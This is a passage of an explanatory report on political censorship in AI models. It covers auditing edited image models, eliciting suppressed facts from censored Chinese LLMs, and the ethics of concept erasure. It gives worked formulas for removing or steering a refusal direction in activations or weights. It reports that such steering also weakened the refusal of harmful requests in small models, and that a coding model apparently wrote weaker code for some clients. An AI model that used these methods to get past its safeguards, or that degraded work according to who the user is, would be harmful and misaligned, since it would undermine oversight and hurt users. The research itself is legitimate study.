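An audit should also include non-Chinese models. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 72% of prompts in Simplified Chinese about China and 66% of those in Traditional Chinese about Taiwan, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. Without such a comparison, an auditor could easily mistake an American company's caution about foreign politics for Beijing's influence.

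### A test for an edited image model

An auditor could start by pairing a dissident with a non-political figure whom the unedited model draws about equally well, the Taiwanese flag with another flag of similar complexity, and Tank Man with an equally famous news photograph. Testing protests in other countries would help show whether the model blocks Chinese events in particular or protests in general.

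Each subject then needs prompts in several languages that use its name, other common names and descriptions that don't name it. The auditor would run them on the hosted service, the downloaded weights and an earlier version believed to be unedited. Using the same random noise for both sets of weights would make the pictures easier to compare. Where possible, the hosted test should use the same model version as the downloaded weights.

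Suppose the results looked like this. The numbers are invented and give the share of pictures in which reviewers, working from reference photographs, recognise the person:

| Subject | Earlier weights, named | New weights, named | New weights, described | Hosted service, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident | 60% | 3% | 35% | Blocked |
| Matched scientist | 62% | 59% | 37% | 58% |

The dissident's score fell by 57 percentage points between versions, while the scientist's fell by 3. The new model can still draw the dissident from a description, so it hasn't lost the likeness. An edit that redirects the name would fit this pattern well. If the new weights drew the dissident normally and only the website failed, a service filter would be the better explanation. If the earlier version couldn't draw the dissident either, the training data might never have included enough photographs.

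Behaviour alone would still leave room for targeted retraining. Access to both sets of weights would allow a more direct check. If a developer used UCE, subtracting the old matrix from the new one in its formula gives:

W − W₀ = W₀ [Σᵢ (aᵢ − cᵢ)cᵢᵀ] (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Each target contributes one product of a column and a row to the difference. Apart from rounding, ten targets therefore produce a difference with at most ten independent patterns, however large the matrix is. Such a change, confined to the key and value matrices, would be a strong sign of a direct edit but not proof, because some low-compute fine-tuning methods also make changes with few independent patterns.

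The auditor could then multiply the difference by the vectors of thousands of names and rank the names by how far they move. In the earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, the target moves by 1.41, the anchor by 1.06, the unlisted neighbour by 0.49 and the protected concept by zero. On a real model, the auditor could use this ranking to find a local activist whom they would not have thought to include in a list of prompts.

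This works best if the edit is the only change between versions. Full retraining would make the edit hard to find among millions of other changes, and a method that trains many layers would leave a less regular pattern than UCE. Models without separate cross-attention layers would need a different calculation.

A developer could also edit a model before its first release, so outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. The auditor could then search for inputs that make the model depict the missing person, since models edited in laboratory studies can often still produce a likeness of the person erased. Running the same search for invented people and for the matched subjects would show how often it produces a convincing face by chance.

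Some of the material for a test is already available. Sand AI's *MAGI 2 preview*, from August 2026, includes about 307 gigabytes of downloadable files, and the company labels each version of the accompanying software so that researchers can state which one they used. An auditor could run the preview alongside Sand AI's hosted service. An unedited version for comparison would be harder to find and might require the company's cooperation.

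## Experiments inside censored models

Censored language models still contain much of the information they withhold. Researchers have established this on open-weight models, which they can retrain, alter while the models run, and query without a service filter. Several Chinese models produced suppressed facts after changes that added no information about the censored subjects. Thorough erasure would have prevented this, so the developers don't seem to have thoroughly erased information about famous subjects such as Tiananmen.

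### Drawing out withheld facts

A model that has lost a fact can't state it in any conversation. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this to test two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and picked 90 that one of the Qwen models tended to answer badly. Their answer key held more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an uncensored American model and checked with another. For a question about the symbols people use to remember 4 June 1989, the key included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

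The researchers then tried three broad methods of getting more truthful answers. They changed the format of the conversation, put truthful answers to other questions ahead of the sensitive one, or trained the model further in honesty. The smaller model supplied 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question without any of these methods, and 73% after the honesty training. A fact counted only if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

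The training examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they can't have supplied the facts. A model could guess a few facts, such as people lighting candles at a vigil, but hardly that the protesters built a statue called the Goddess of Democracy. The model may never have learned the missing 27% of the facts, may still have been suppressing them, or may not have mentioned them.

Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the original model sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused. This made the test harder for methods that only remove refusals, but it also skewed the test towards subjects on which the model clearly had some knowledge. The 73% is therefore not an estimate for censored subjects in general, and it is weak evidence about people too obscure to appear in a list of well-known topics.

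Some of the techniques seem to disrupt the censorship regardless of their content. Training on ordinary chat examples and filling the conversation with unrelated exchanges both made the answers more truthful. But the training made the model less honest when DeepSeek had written the answers in the chat examples.

Two techniques that need no access to the weights also worked on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three scored below 30% for honesty beforehand and considerably higher afterwards. No technique eliminated all false answers.

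The censored models could also identify many of their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues attributed a Qwen model's answers to another model and asked it whether they were accurate, its verdicts were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

### How to find a direction and remove it

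Other researchers have tried to change the censorship itself by looking for a direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with one idea. At each layer, the model represents what it has read so far as a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, the list has 4,096 numbers.

To find a political direction, a researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, one politically sensitive and one not, and records the activations at a chosen layer. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. Features that vary within both sets tend to cancel out, so the difference mostly reflects what separates the sets.

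Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sensitive prompts average (5, 5) and the others (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt produces the activity h = (4, 3). Its component along the direction is h · v = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. To remove it, the researcher replaces h with:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

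At a strength of α = 1, the result is (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along v. The component at right angles to v does not change. At α = 2, the result is (−1.76, −4.68), whose component along v is −4.8, so the formula has reversed that component instead of removing it. Researchers can also strengthen a direction by adding a multiple of v.

Researchers can make the change while the model runs or write it permanently into the weights. If a layer adds Wx to the model's activity, where W is a weight matrix and x is the layer's input, then replacing W with W − vvᵀW removes the component along v from everything the layer adds. Doing this in every such layer prevents the model from adding anything along v to its activity. Casademunt and colleagues included Qwen models that someone else had already altered this way, using a direction for refusing harmful requests in general, not political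 ones.

### Why perfect detection proves little

For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank of MACE AI examined nine open-weight models from five developers. Eight were Chinese and one was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and all had fewer than ten billion weights. He wrote 24 politically sensitive prompts on six subjects, including Tibet, Hong Kong and Covid, and matched each with a factual prompt on a subject that isn't sensitive in China.

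He first tested whether the models' internal activity distinguished the two sets. At each layer he trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates the recorded numbers with one flat boundary. The probes classified all 48 prompts correctly at every layer tested in every model.

This result is weak evidence that the models have a specific mechanism for detecting forbidden politics. In Qwen3-8B, probes also scored 100% at distinguishing food from technology and geography from music, and they scored 100% at nearly every layer even when Frank shuffled the sensitivity labels at random.

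On a flat sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie on one line. With four points, this sometimes fails. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split 48 points almost any way. A perfect score on the training prompts therefore shows only that there were far fewer prompts than dimensions.

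For a fairer test, Frank trained probes on five of the six subjects and tested them on prompts from the sixth, which they had never seen. Probes trained on random labels do no better than chance (about 50%) on unseen prompts. With the true labels, average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. The models therefore represent something that sensitive Chinese subjects have in common.

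These scores are slightly inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of middle layers chosen in advance. Some subjects had only one sensitive prompt and one control.

Even a valid score on unseen subjects isn't evidence of censorship. Phi-4-mini scored 99%, though Chinese regulators had no control over how Microsoft trained it. Any model that has read enough about China could learn that Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang belong together. To connect this pattern with censorship, a researcher has to change the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

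### What happened when the direction was removed

Frank removed the political direction from four models. He reports that three of them, GLM-4, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. He also removed a direction for refusing harmful requests, as a comparison. People sorted 32 answers from the three models under each condition:

| Type of answer | Unaltered models | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
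|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 (46.9%) | 17 (53.1%) | 14 (43.8%) |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the official manner | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented, misdated or empty | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| About the wrong event | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the answers described the wrong event, so removing the direction didn't disrupt the models' knowledge of history. But the unaltered models hadn't confused events either, and removing the direction added only two accurate answers out of 32. Removing the safety direction did about as well if partly factual answers count. These results are compatible with a small improvement or none.

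The models also had little censorship to remove. In another of Frank's tests, none of the three refused any of the 32 sensitive questions in English. The small DeepSeek model was far more restricted in Chinese, where human reviewers classed 78% of its answers as propaganda, so a removal test in Chinese would have been more informative.

After Frank removed its political direction, the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but rarely answered accurately. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party in the 1950s. Frank counts 72% of its 96 answers as confabulation, meaning confident invention: 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 14% were vague filler. Another 19% were garbled, and about 1% were accurate.

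Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores the signal to censor and the facts about the subject in the same direction. If that is right, the model's censorship is partly inseparable from its knowledge, and removing the censorship by this method also removes the censored facts.

Another possible explanation is that the intervention was too strong. Frank tried values of α from 2 to 20. At 8, which was enough to eliminate refusals in his main sweep, the formula reverses the component along the direction and makes it seven times as large, which could easily push the model into a state that never occurred in training. Removing the safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events, which counts against this explanation. But the size of the push depends on how large the component already is, and political prompts probably have a much larger component along the political direction.

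As a check, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as random directions. In Qwen3-8B, none of these removals changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 percentage points.

### One event or politics in general

The effect of removing a direction depended heavily on the prompts used to extract it. When Frank extracted a direction from Tiananmen prompts alone, removing it cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of such prompts from about 100% to zero. Removing a direction extracted from eight subjects cut refusals across a broader set of prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, not much more than removing the control directions did. The broad direction captures what the subjects share, but much of what triggers each refusal appears to be specific to its subject.

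This suggests that using one direction per subject would work better than using a general one for politics, whether to lift the censorship or add to it. This fits concept editing quite well, since the narrow target was also easier to control.

The Tiananmen result needs a better test, however. Four of the eight prompts Frank used to choose the strength also appeared in the evaluation. He repeated the experiment with separate prompts and considers the problem resolved. But the unaltered model already answered both new evaluation prompts and eight further ones, so they can't be used to test whether the method stops refusals.

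The directions don't carry over between models either. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, which has lists of the same length, and GLM-4's refusals fell only from five to four out of 48 prompts. Researchers have to measure the direction separately in each model, which takes little computation but requires the weights.

### From detecting a subject to deflecting it

Frank proposes that censorship happens in three stages. The model detects a sensitive subject, a learned rule determines how to treat it, and the model then refuses, repeats the official account or answers normally. He calls the middle stage routing. On this view, post-training adds a rule about when the model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge in place.

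Yi-1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, seems to have the first stage without the second. Probes could separate sensitive from ordinary prompts using the model's internal activity, but it refused none of the questions in English and 6.2% in Chinese. This evidence is limited because Frank left Yi out of his main results over the quality of the data, and his table of scores on unseen subjects doesn't include it. A probe's success on the prompts it was trained on would be weak evidence for Yi, as it is for the other models.

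*How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces the middle stage in more detail in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using both political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. In all three models, a small component partway through the network starts a signal towards refusal, and later attention heads, which pass information between tokens, strengthen it. Disabling that component suppressed most of the later contributions that the study tested.

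In Qwen3-8B, this trigger accounts for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output, so a search for only the components with the largest direct effect would miss it. The trigger doesn't produce a refusal by itself, and its location differs between models. Still, a refusal that depends on a few components is easier to alter than one spread evenly through billions of weights.

The result of the routing can also change from one model generation to the next. Frank put 16 provocative or accusatory questions in Chinese to four Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 for neutral to 5 for answers that repeat the Party's account and deny established facts:

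| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose before falling to zero, while framing rose throughout. All the models scored about 1 on equivalent questions about Western history, such as the Kent State shootings of 1970, so they didn't defend every government. The pattern resembles the shift auditors found in Alibaba's vision-language models.

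The exact scores are less reliable. In a separate check on 96 answers, Gemini classed 43 as evasive in the official manner, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of them. Nobody has compared the perfect 5.00 with human judgements. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were also short set phrases that Gemini rated as close to refusals. But human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, so the heavy state-aligned framing found in this family isn't just a product of Gemini's scoring.

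Small samples are also a problem, as Frank found in a wider comparison of models. With eight prompts, Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than equivalent Western ones, but with 32 prompts the difference fell to 9 points. The Qwen series used only 16 prompts per model, so the change from one refusal to four and then to none could partly be luck.

### Turning political refusals down and up

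In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) give the most direct demonstration so far of concept-level political control. They used the same set of directions to reduce political refusals in a Chinese model and then to increase them. They steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activity as it wrote, without changing its weights.

The main test used Qwen3-Next-80B, which has about ten times as many weights as the models Frank studied. To recognise refusals, the team first had another language model judge several answers to each prompt. They counted propaganda, changes of subject and missing information as refusals, along with explicit ones. They then compared Qwen's activity on 1,497 politically sensitive prompts with its activity on 3,712 others, which included mathematics, programming and everyday conversation.

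They didn't simply subtract the averages. If Δ is the difference between the averages, their basic correction calculates the direction as:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Σ measures how much the activity varies among prompts that the model answers normally, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose Δ is (2, 2), and the variances among ordinary prompts are 4 for the first number and 1 for the second. Ignoring λ, the formula gives (0.5, 2), so the direction relies mostly on the second number, because the first often varies even among ordinary prompts. The best-performing version also gave more weight to clear refusals and clear answers than to borderline responses.

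The team applied a small push at 16 layers instead of a large one at a single layer. It then tested the steered model on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse, and repeated the experiment on two much smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights | 92.4% / 23.8% | 99% / 99% |
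| 4 billion weights, with written reasoning | 81.5% / 34.7% | 98% / 78% |
| 4 billion weights, without it | 89.1% / 32.6% | 99% / 55% |

In the large model, the change removed most of the political restrictions without affecting the safety test results. In the small models, it also increased compliance with harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that larger models represent different kinds of refusal separately, while the representations overlap in smaller ones. Three models from one family are too few to establish this. Frank's finding of almost no overlap between political and safety directions in the small Qwen3-8B also seems to count against it, although directions that don't overlap may still affect the same later components.

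The 23.8% refusal rate is the best result from eight combinations of method and training data on the large model. With the other seven, the model still refused between 27% and 67% of the political prompts, and its safety weakened more. The best version also lowered the model's score on an engineering test from 76.9% to 67.7%, although its score on school mathematics barely changed. Some of the remaining refusals may be reasonable, because the political prompts include requests that could count as incitement.

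To add refusals, the researchers steered the model in the opposite direction and tested it on prompts about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing. The unsteered model refused 25% of them. Mild steering raised this to nearly 50% and hardly affected ordinary requests, while stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in ordinary refusals. When the researchers pushed the refusal rate towards 100%, the model also refused most ordinary requests and became largely unusable.

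A company running this model could therefore make it much less willing to discuss politics, without having to retrain it. The control is still crude, because it targeted politics as a whole and the model didn't refuse at least half of the political questions at the setting that barely affected ordinary requests. A censor would usually want something narrower, such as refusals about one dissident. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen examples could target particular topics, or produce deflections and omissions instead of plain refusals, but they didn't demonstrate this.

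Another experiment changed the political slant of the answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a network to look for internal features that one model has and another lacks. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3-8B and another in a version of DeepSeek-R1. They varied each feature's strength from −4 to +4 on 30 neutrally worded questions about topics such as Taiwan's status and the ban on Falun Gong, and had Claude score how closely the answers followed the government's position. Strengthening the feature in Qwen3-8B made the model bring up official narratives unprompted, which is closer to state-aligned framing than to refusal.

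The two experiments show what someone with access to a model can do, but they do not show that Alibaba, DeepSeek or any government has controlled a released model in this way.

### Modified Qwen models

By late 2026, several companies were publishing versions of Chinese models with reduced political restrictions. Multiverse Computing (2026), where García-Ferrero and his co-authors work, released altered versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B in July. It says it removed the restrictions from the weights, so no special software has to run alongside the model.

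On 31 October, Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B that it had changed with what it calls a "targeted weight edit". *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports a test in which the company asked the questions from Pan and Xu's audit in Chinese. A language model classified 98 of the original model's 113 answers on sensitive subjects as censored, compared with 4 after the edit.

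If the figures are right, this is a striking example of a weight edit that changes political behaviour. But Interpretic hasn't named the judge model, said whether people checked its verdicts, or published a paper or code. The edit could be the removal of a direction, a small amount of retraining or something else. The company also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. For example, a test that checked only for refusals would have counted Qwen3-8B's incorrect account of Pearl Harbor as a success.

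Hirundo, another company, uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one kind of behaviour. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, presents its work on a Qwen model for programmers. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes ordinary post-training on Qwen3.8-27B, the same original that Interpretic edited. Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, reports that this took 52.8 million tokens of training text, a tiny amount by current standards. Every figure in the table comes from the company that made the modified model:

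| Company | Original model | Test | Censored or slanted answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 questions from Pan and Xu, in Chinese | 86.7% / 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B | Its own 500 questions | 89.8% / 2.8% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Its own 500 questions | 46.6% / 4.0% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Its own 803 prompts | 22% / 0.9% |

The same starting model has a censorship rate of 86.7% in the first row and 22% in the last. The tests differ enough to explain the gap. Interpretic asked only about sensitive Chinese politics, while Nous Research covered seven categories of values and counted propaganda. So the "before" figures depend heavily on the questions, and the "after" figures can't show which company did the best job.

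All three companies benefit from reporting a large improvement, and no outside group had replicated Interpretic's or Hirundo's results by 1 November. Still, four large reductions by different methods make it likely that the restrictions are easy to weaken. The academic experiments support the same conclusion, and the researchers who ran them had less commercial interest in the results.

Removing one slant can also introduce another. Nous Research set out to "reinforce Western values", and Hirundo calls its models "Westernized". A low score for Chinese propaganda doesn't mean the new answers are balanced, and neither company's headline figure measures balance.

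Hirundo also tested whether political training affects tasks that are not overtly political. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the stated client. At least one standard attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

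After Hirundo's retraining, these gaps were no longer statistically significant, although another comparison still showed a gap for the American contractor. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness was in the weights and came from the model's political alignment. The weakness was plausibly in the weights, because the company ran the model itself. The political cause is less certain, since retraining can change many behaviors at once, and Hirundo had chosen the task with the clearest gap from 11 programming tasks. The company acknowledges it can't tell whether anyone put the weakness there on purpose.

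### Retained knowledge and its limits

The simplest explanation for these results is that the models learned to censor facts they still contain. If a model produces suppressed facts after unrelated training, it must already have contained them. If a model stops refusing when a researcher changes its activations in a few layers, its refusal mechanism was probably at least partly separate from the facts.

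Some of the distortion may predate chat training. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which has not had that training. For 31 facts about sensitive Chinese subjects, the study measured how much more probability the model assigned to the true completion than to the alternative. The true completion was more probable on 8 of 9 subjects when the wording was neutral, but for only 6 of 22 facts when it was pointed, accusatory or provocative.

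Chat training can't have caused those failures. The model may have learned them from state media or from a web that censors had already cleaned, or it may handle loaded wording badly. In the same study, steering a smaller base model on five other facts produced no correct answers in any of 30 settings. So lifting a refusal may reveal a one-sided account, and there may be no suppressed answer to recover.

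García-Ferrero and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't supply knowledge a model never had. But they found several viewpoints on sensitive subjects in a model that refused 92% of questions about those subjects, and they conclude that removing a subject completely from modern training data is extremely hard. Tiananmen is probably that hard to remove, since it appears in millions of documents in many languages, but a local activist whose name appeared on a few deleted pages may not be.

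The experiments also do not establish how the developers installed the behaviour. Ordinary post-training would explain it well, but a direct edit that added a refusal direction to the weights could produce a similar model, and a researcher could remove that direction by the same subtraction. Reversing the censorship therefore shows only where it can be changed. The recovered facts are, however, evidence against an edit that deleted the knowledge.

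This kind of censorship only temporarily hinders anyone who holds the model's weights. A company abroad can download a Qwen model and steer or retrain it, or start from someone else's modified copy, and Alibaba can't prevent this. Someone who uses the model through a website can't change the model, but can sometimes draw out a withheld fact by changing the conversation.

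## When the same technique is safety and when it is censorship

The formula that removes nudity from an image model can also remove a president's likeness. Several model-editing researchers have warned that governments could use it for censorship, and others argue more broadly that AI safety research gives censors tools. How worrying this is depends on what the research adds to the methods censors already have, and on where safety ends and censorship begins.

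### The dual-use argument

A dual-use technique can serve both a protective and a harmful purpose without any change to the technique itself. The argument that concept editing is dual-use has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An editing method accepts any target.
2. Whoever controls the weights chooses the target.
3. Some of the people who control weights, or who can give orders to those who do, want to suppress political information.
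4. Research that makes editing cheaper, more precise or more durable therefore also helps censors.

The method's neutrality is already a premise of the argument, so replying that only its users can be at fault doesn't weaken the argument, though it may settle who deserves the blame. Researchers also can't easily make the method favor good causes. They could publish a version that replaces every target with a grey square and a notice, which would be good enough for nudity, but a censor would only have to enter a different anchor instead.

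The experiments suggest that "any target" is an exaggeration, since editing removes a named person much more easily than an event. The conclusion that a better tool leads to more censorship also holds only if censors don't already have one that works as well, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

### From a chatbot's opinions to AI safety in general

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gave an early version of the warning. Their system, SERAC, changes how a chatbot talks about a chosen topic. The operator stores an instruction such as "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", and a small classifier compares each new prompt with the stored instructions. If one probably applies, a second small model writes the answer accordingly. Otherwise the original chatbot answers.

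The very small chatbot in the experiment usually disparaged vaccines, but it consistently praised them with the instruction in place. In a test across many topics, SERAC scored 0.99 out of 1 for expressing the requested opinion and staying on topic, while three other methods scored about 0.5. SERAC left the chatbot's answers on other topics unchanged.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that making a chatbot less hostile to vaccines may benefit public health, but warn that oppressive governments may require companies to edit chatbots to output propaganda on particular political or cultural topics. They call model editing dual-use and ask for care in distributing and deploying it.

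SERAC is closer to a service filter than to concept editing as defined here, because it doesn't change the chatbot's weights or internal activity. Anyone who downloaded the weights would get the original opinions. SERAC needs little storage, though. Each instruction takes about 3 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them, the minimum size of a Chinese keyword library, would fit in about 30 megabytes. But Mitchell and colleagues tested no more than 75 at once.

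In his warning about unlearning, *Machine Unlearning* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable to everyone, from blocking it, which makes existing information inaccessible to some people. His example of blocking is the European court ruling that made Google remove search results about a Spanish man's old financial troubles. The information stayed online, and Europeans could still find it by making their connection appear to come from another region. A service filter blocks information in this sense, whereas successfully erasing it from a model would delete it.

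Floridi mostly welcomes unlearning, because it could give people a "right to be unlearnt" by AI models. But he worries about who decides what is undesirable. He writes that unlearning could become a powerful tool for censorship and propaganda in the hands of people "from autocrats to criminals", and he compares the result to *damnatio memoriae*, the Roman practice of removing disgraced people from monuments and records. He was writing about a method that worked completely, but later experiments recovered much of what researchers had tried to erase, so the tool is weaker than the one he feared.

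Ball and Hackemann extend the argument to alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They point out that this definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values count. A company can train a model to withhold instructions for making a bomb, and the same method can make it withhold a historical fact.

They go further than the earlier warnings by claiming that the misuse is already happening. Their evidence includes Chinese data filtering, the prompts that Chinese models must refuse, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's political tone changed quickly after Musk promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with. The change apparently came from Grok's standing instructions. These cases are good evidence about alignment methods in general, but none involves erasing a single concept from a model.

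### Do censors need better methods?

A government that wants to censor AI already has other ways to do it, such as banning foreign models, as China has, or making companies filter their services. Ball and Hackemann mention bans as one objection to their argument but don't answer it directly.

Floridi gives another reason to doubt that censors will rely on erasure. Blocking is cheaper than deleting and much easier to reverse, so he expects it to be unlearning's biggest competitor unless the law requires deletion. Reversibility is useful to a censor because officials can fall out of favour from one year to the next. Nearly everything found in audits of Chinese chatbots looks like filtering or ordinary post-training, which fits Floridi's prediction.

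Still, bans and visible filters have a drawback for the government, because people can tell that it is hiding something. A silently edited domestic model would let a country benefit from the technology while making the censorship less obvious.

Companies already use post-training to restrict chatbots, so better concept erasure would probably add little to a state's control over hosted chatbots. It could add more control over downloadable image generators, which often can't refuse a request.

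### Two tests of misuse

Every safety measure suppresses something, so suppression alone can't be what makes an edit wrong. Ball and Hackemann also accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They propose to count a use as misuse, even on the strictest definition, if it meets either of these conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
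- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decision or challenge it.

Erasing the Tiananmen massacre from a chatbot would meet the first condition. A company that secretly edited its image model to draw a rival's products badly would meet the second.

Political cases are often less clear. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration allows laws to limit rights to protect other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Governments that censor usually say they are protecting public order, so someone independent has to judge whether the restriction is needed. The condition about private interests has a similar weakness, because a ruling party will say that its interests are the public's. It is easier to establish whether users can see and challenge the decision.

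Some people would draw a more radical conclusion and stop alignment research. Ball and Hackemann present a libertarian case for this, which holds that adults should be able to ask for what they like and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, safeguard freedom in the same way as the software that people in repressive countries use to get past internet controls.

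Ball and Hackemann reject the conclusion, citing reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, the help that unrestricted models could give terrorists, and the danger from AI systems that act with little supervision. The libertarian case is also weak for some of the main uses of concept erasure. For example, making a fake nude picture of a classmate harms someone who never consented to it.

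Much of the research on erasure tries to prevent jailbreaks that recover what an edit removed. If it succeeds, the methods that stop someone from making nude pictures will work equally well against someone in a censored country who wants a picture of Tank Man.

### What erasure researchers write about misuse

Many machine-learning conferences ask authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of such statements from a major 2020 conference. It found that most authors discussed harms superficially and emphasised the benefits. Ball and Hackemann also complain that the guidelines for ICML, where their own paper appeared, let many authors meet the requirement with a single stock sentence.

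Statements in the erasure literature vary widely. The following are examples and can't show how common each attitude is.

*GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the same conference as Ball and Hackemann's paper, is unusually direct in warning that people could use erasure to suppress lawful expression, remove political content or "enforce ideological censorship". Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who erased topics such as the Republic of Ireland from language models, also name censorship and "the suppression of legitimate knowledge" as risks. They believe the benefits outweigh the risk, but they don't explain how they weighed them.

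*Semantic Surgery* (2025) notes that judgements about what is undesirable depend on culture, asks who should decide, and warns that erasing artistic styles could limit parody and criticism. It recommends telling users when an erasure is in effect and, where appropriate, giving them some control over it.

Other statements raise related dangers without mentioning governments. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that someone could selectively erase demographic groups or religious identities. *ACE* raises a similar concern about women and ethnic groups, and adds that erasure could conceal problems by making a model "forget" certain facts.

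*Empty SPACE* (2026) considers a different misuse, in which someone replaces a safe concept with an unsafe one. It suggests filtering prompts and finished images as safeguards. These filters might catch an unwanted nude, but they would not help a user whose government had ordered the edit, and the government could use the same filters to censor more.

The ethics statement for SPEED mentions only benefits, such as preventing copyright infringement and privacy violations. The omission of censorship is notable because the method's main advantage is that it handles long lists of names quickly. Its inventors may still have considered censorship, and a warning might not have made the method less useful to a censor.

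### When politics counts as unsafe

Some safety research treats political content as a harm that a system should prevent. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* based its categories on the rules of four image-generation platforms and three large technology companies. Its categories include sexual and violent material because this offends users, copyrighted material because it exposes companies to legal liability, and politically sensitive material because it "provokes public controversy". It is strange to treat controversy as a harm, since most political speech worth protecting causes some controversy.

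Because of this choice, the benchmark recorded a successful defence when UCE removed most of the political figures. A government engineer could use the same scale to measure how well an edit had removed opposition leaders.

*SafeVision*, the image filter with a "Political" category, shows how a narrow rule can become a broad one. According to the paper, OpenAI banned images of politicians, ballot boxes and protests that could influence the political process or serve a campaign, and Midjourney banned images for political campaigns. But the filter's own definition begins with "All the images that contain political content" and covers political cartoons, slogans and graffiti, whether or not an election is near.

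The paper's table of company rules also has an entry for Chinese AI, which cites the political prompts that Baidu's image model reportedly blocks. The table lists this entry beside the American companies' rules as a policy reference for the political category, and does not distinguish preventing election manipulation from protecting a ruling party. The researchers may only have wanted to document what companies block, but anyone who reuses their political category also adopts a definition that treats an ordinary protest photograph as unsafe.

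In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a filter that judges each picture by a written policy supplied with it, so they didn't have to choose a definition themselves. To test it, they had Google's Gemini write five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and applied all five to the same pictures. None of the pictures broke the most permissive policy, while 59% broke the strictest, which forbids even images of a kiss.

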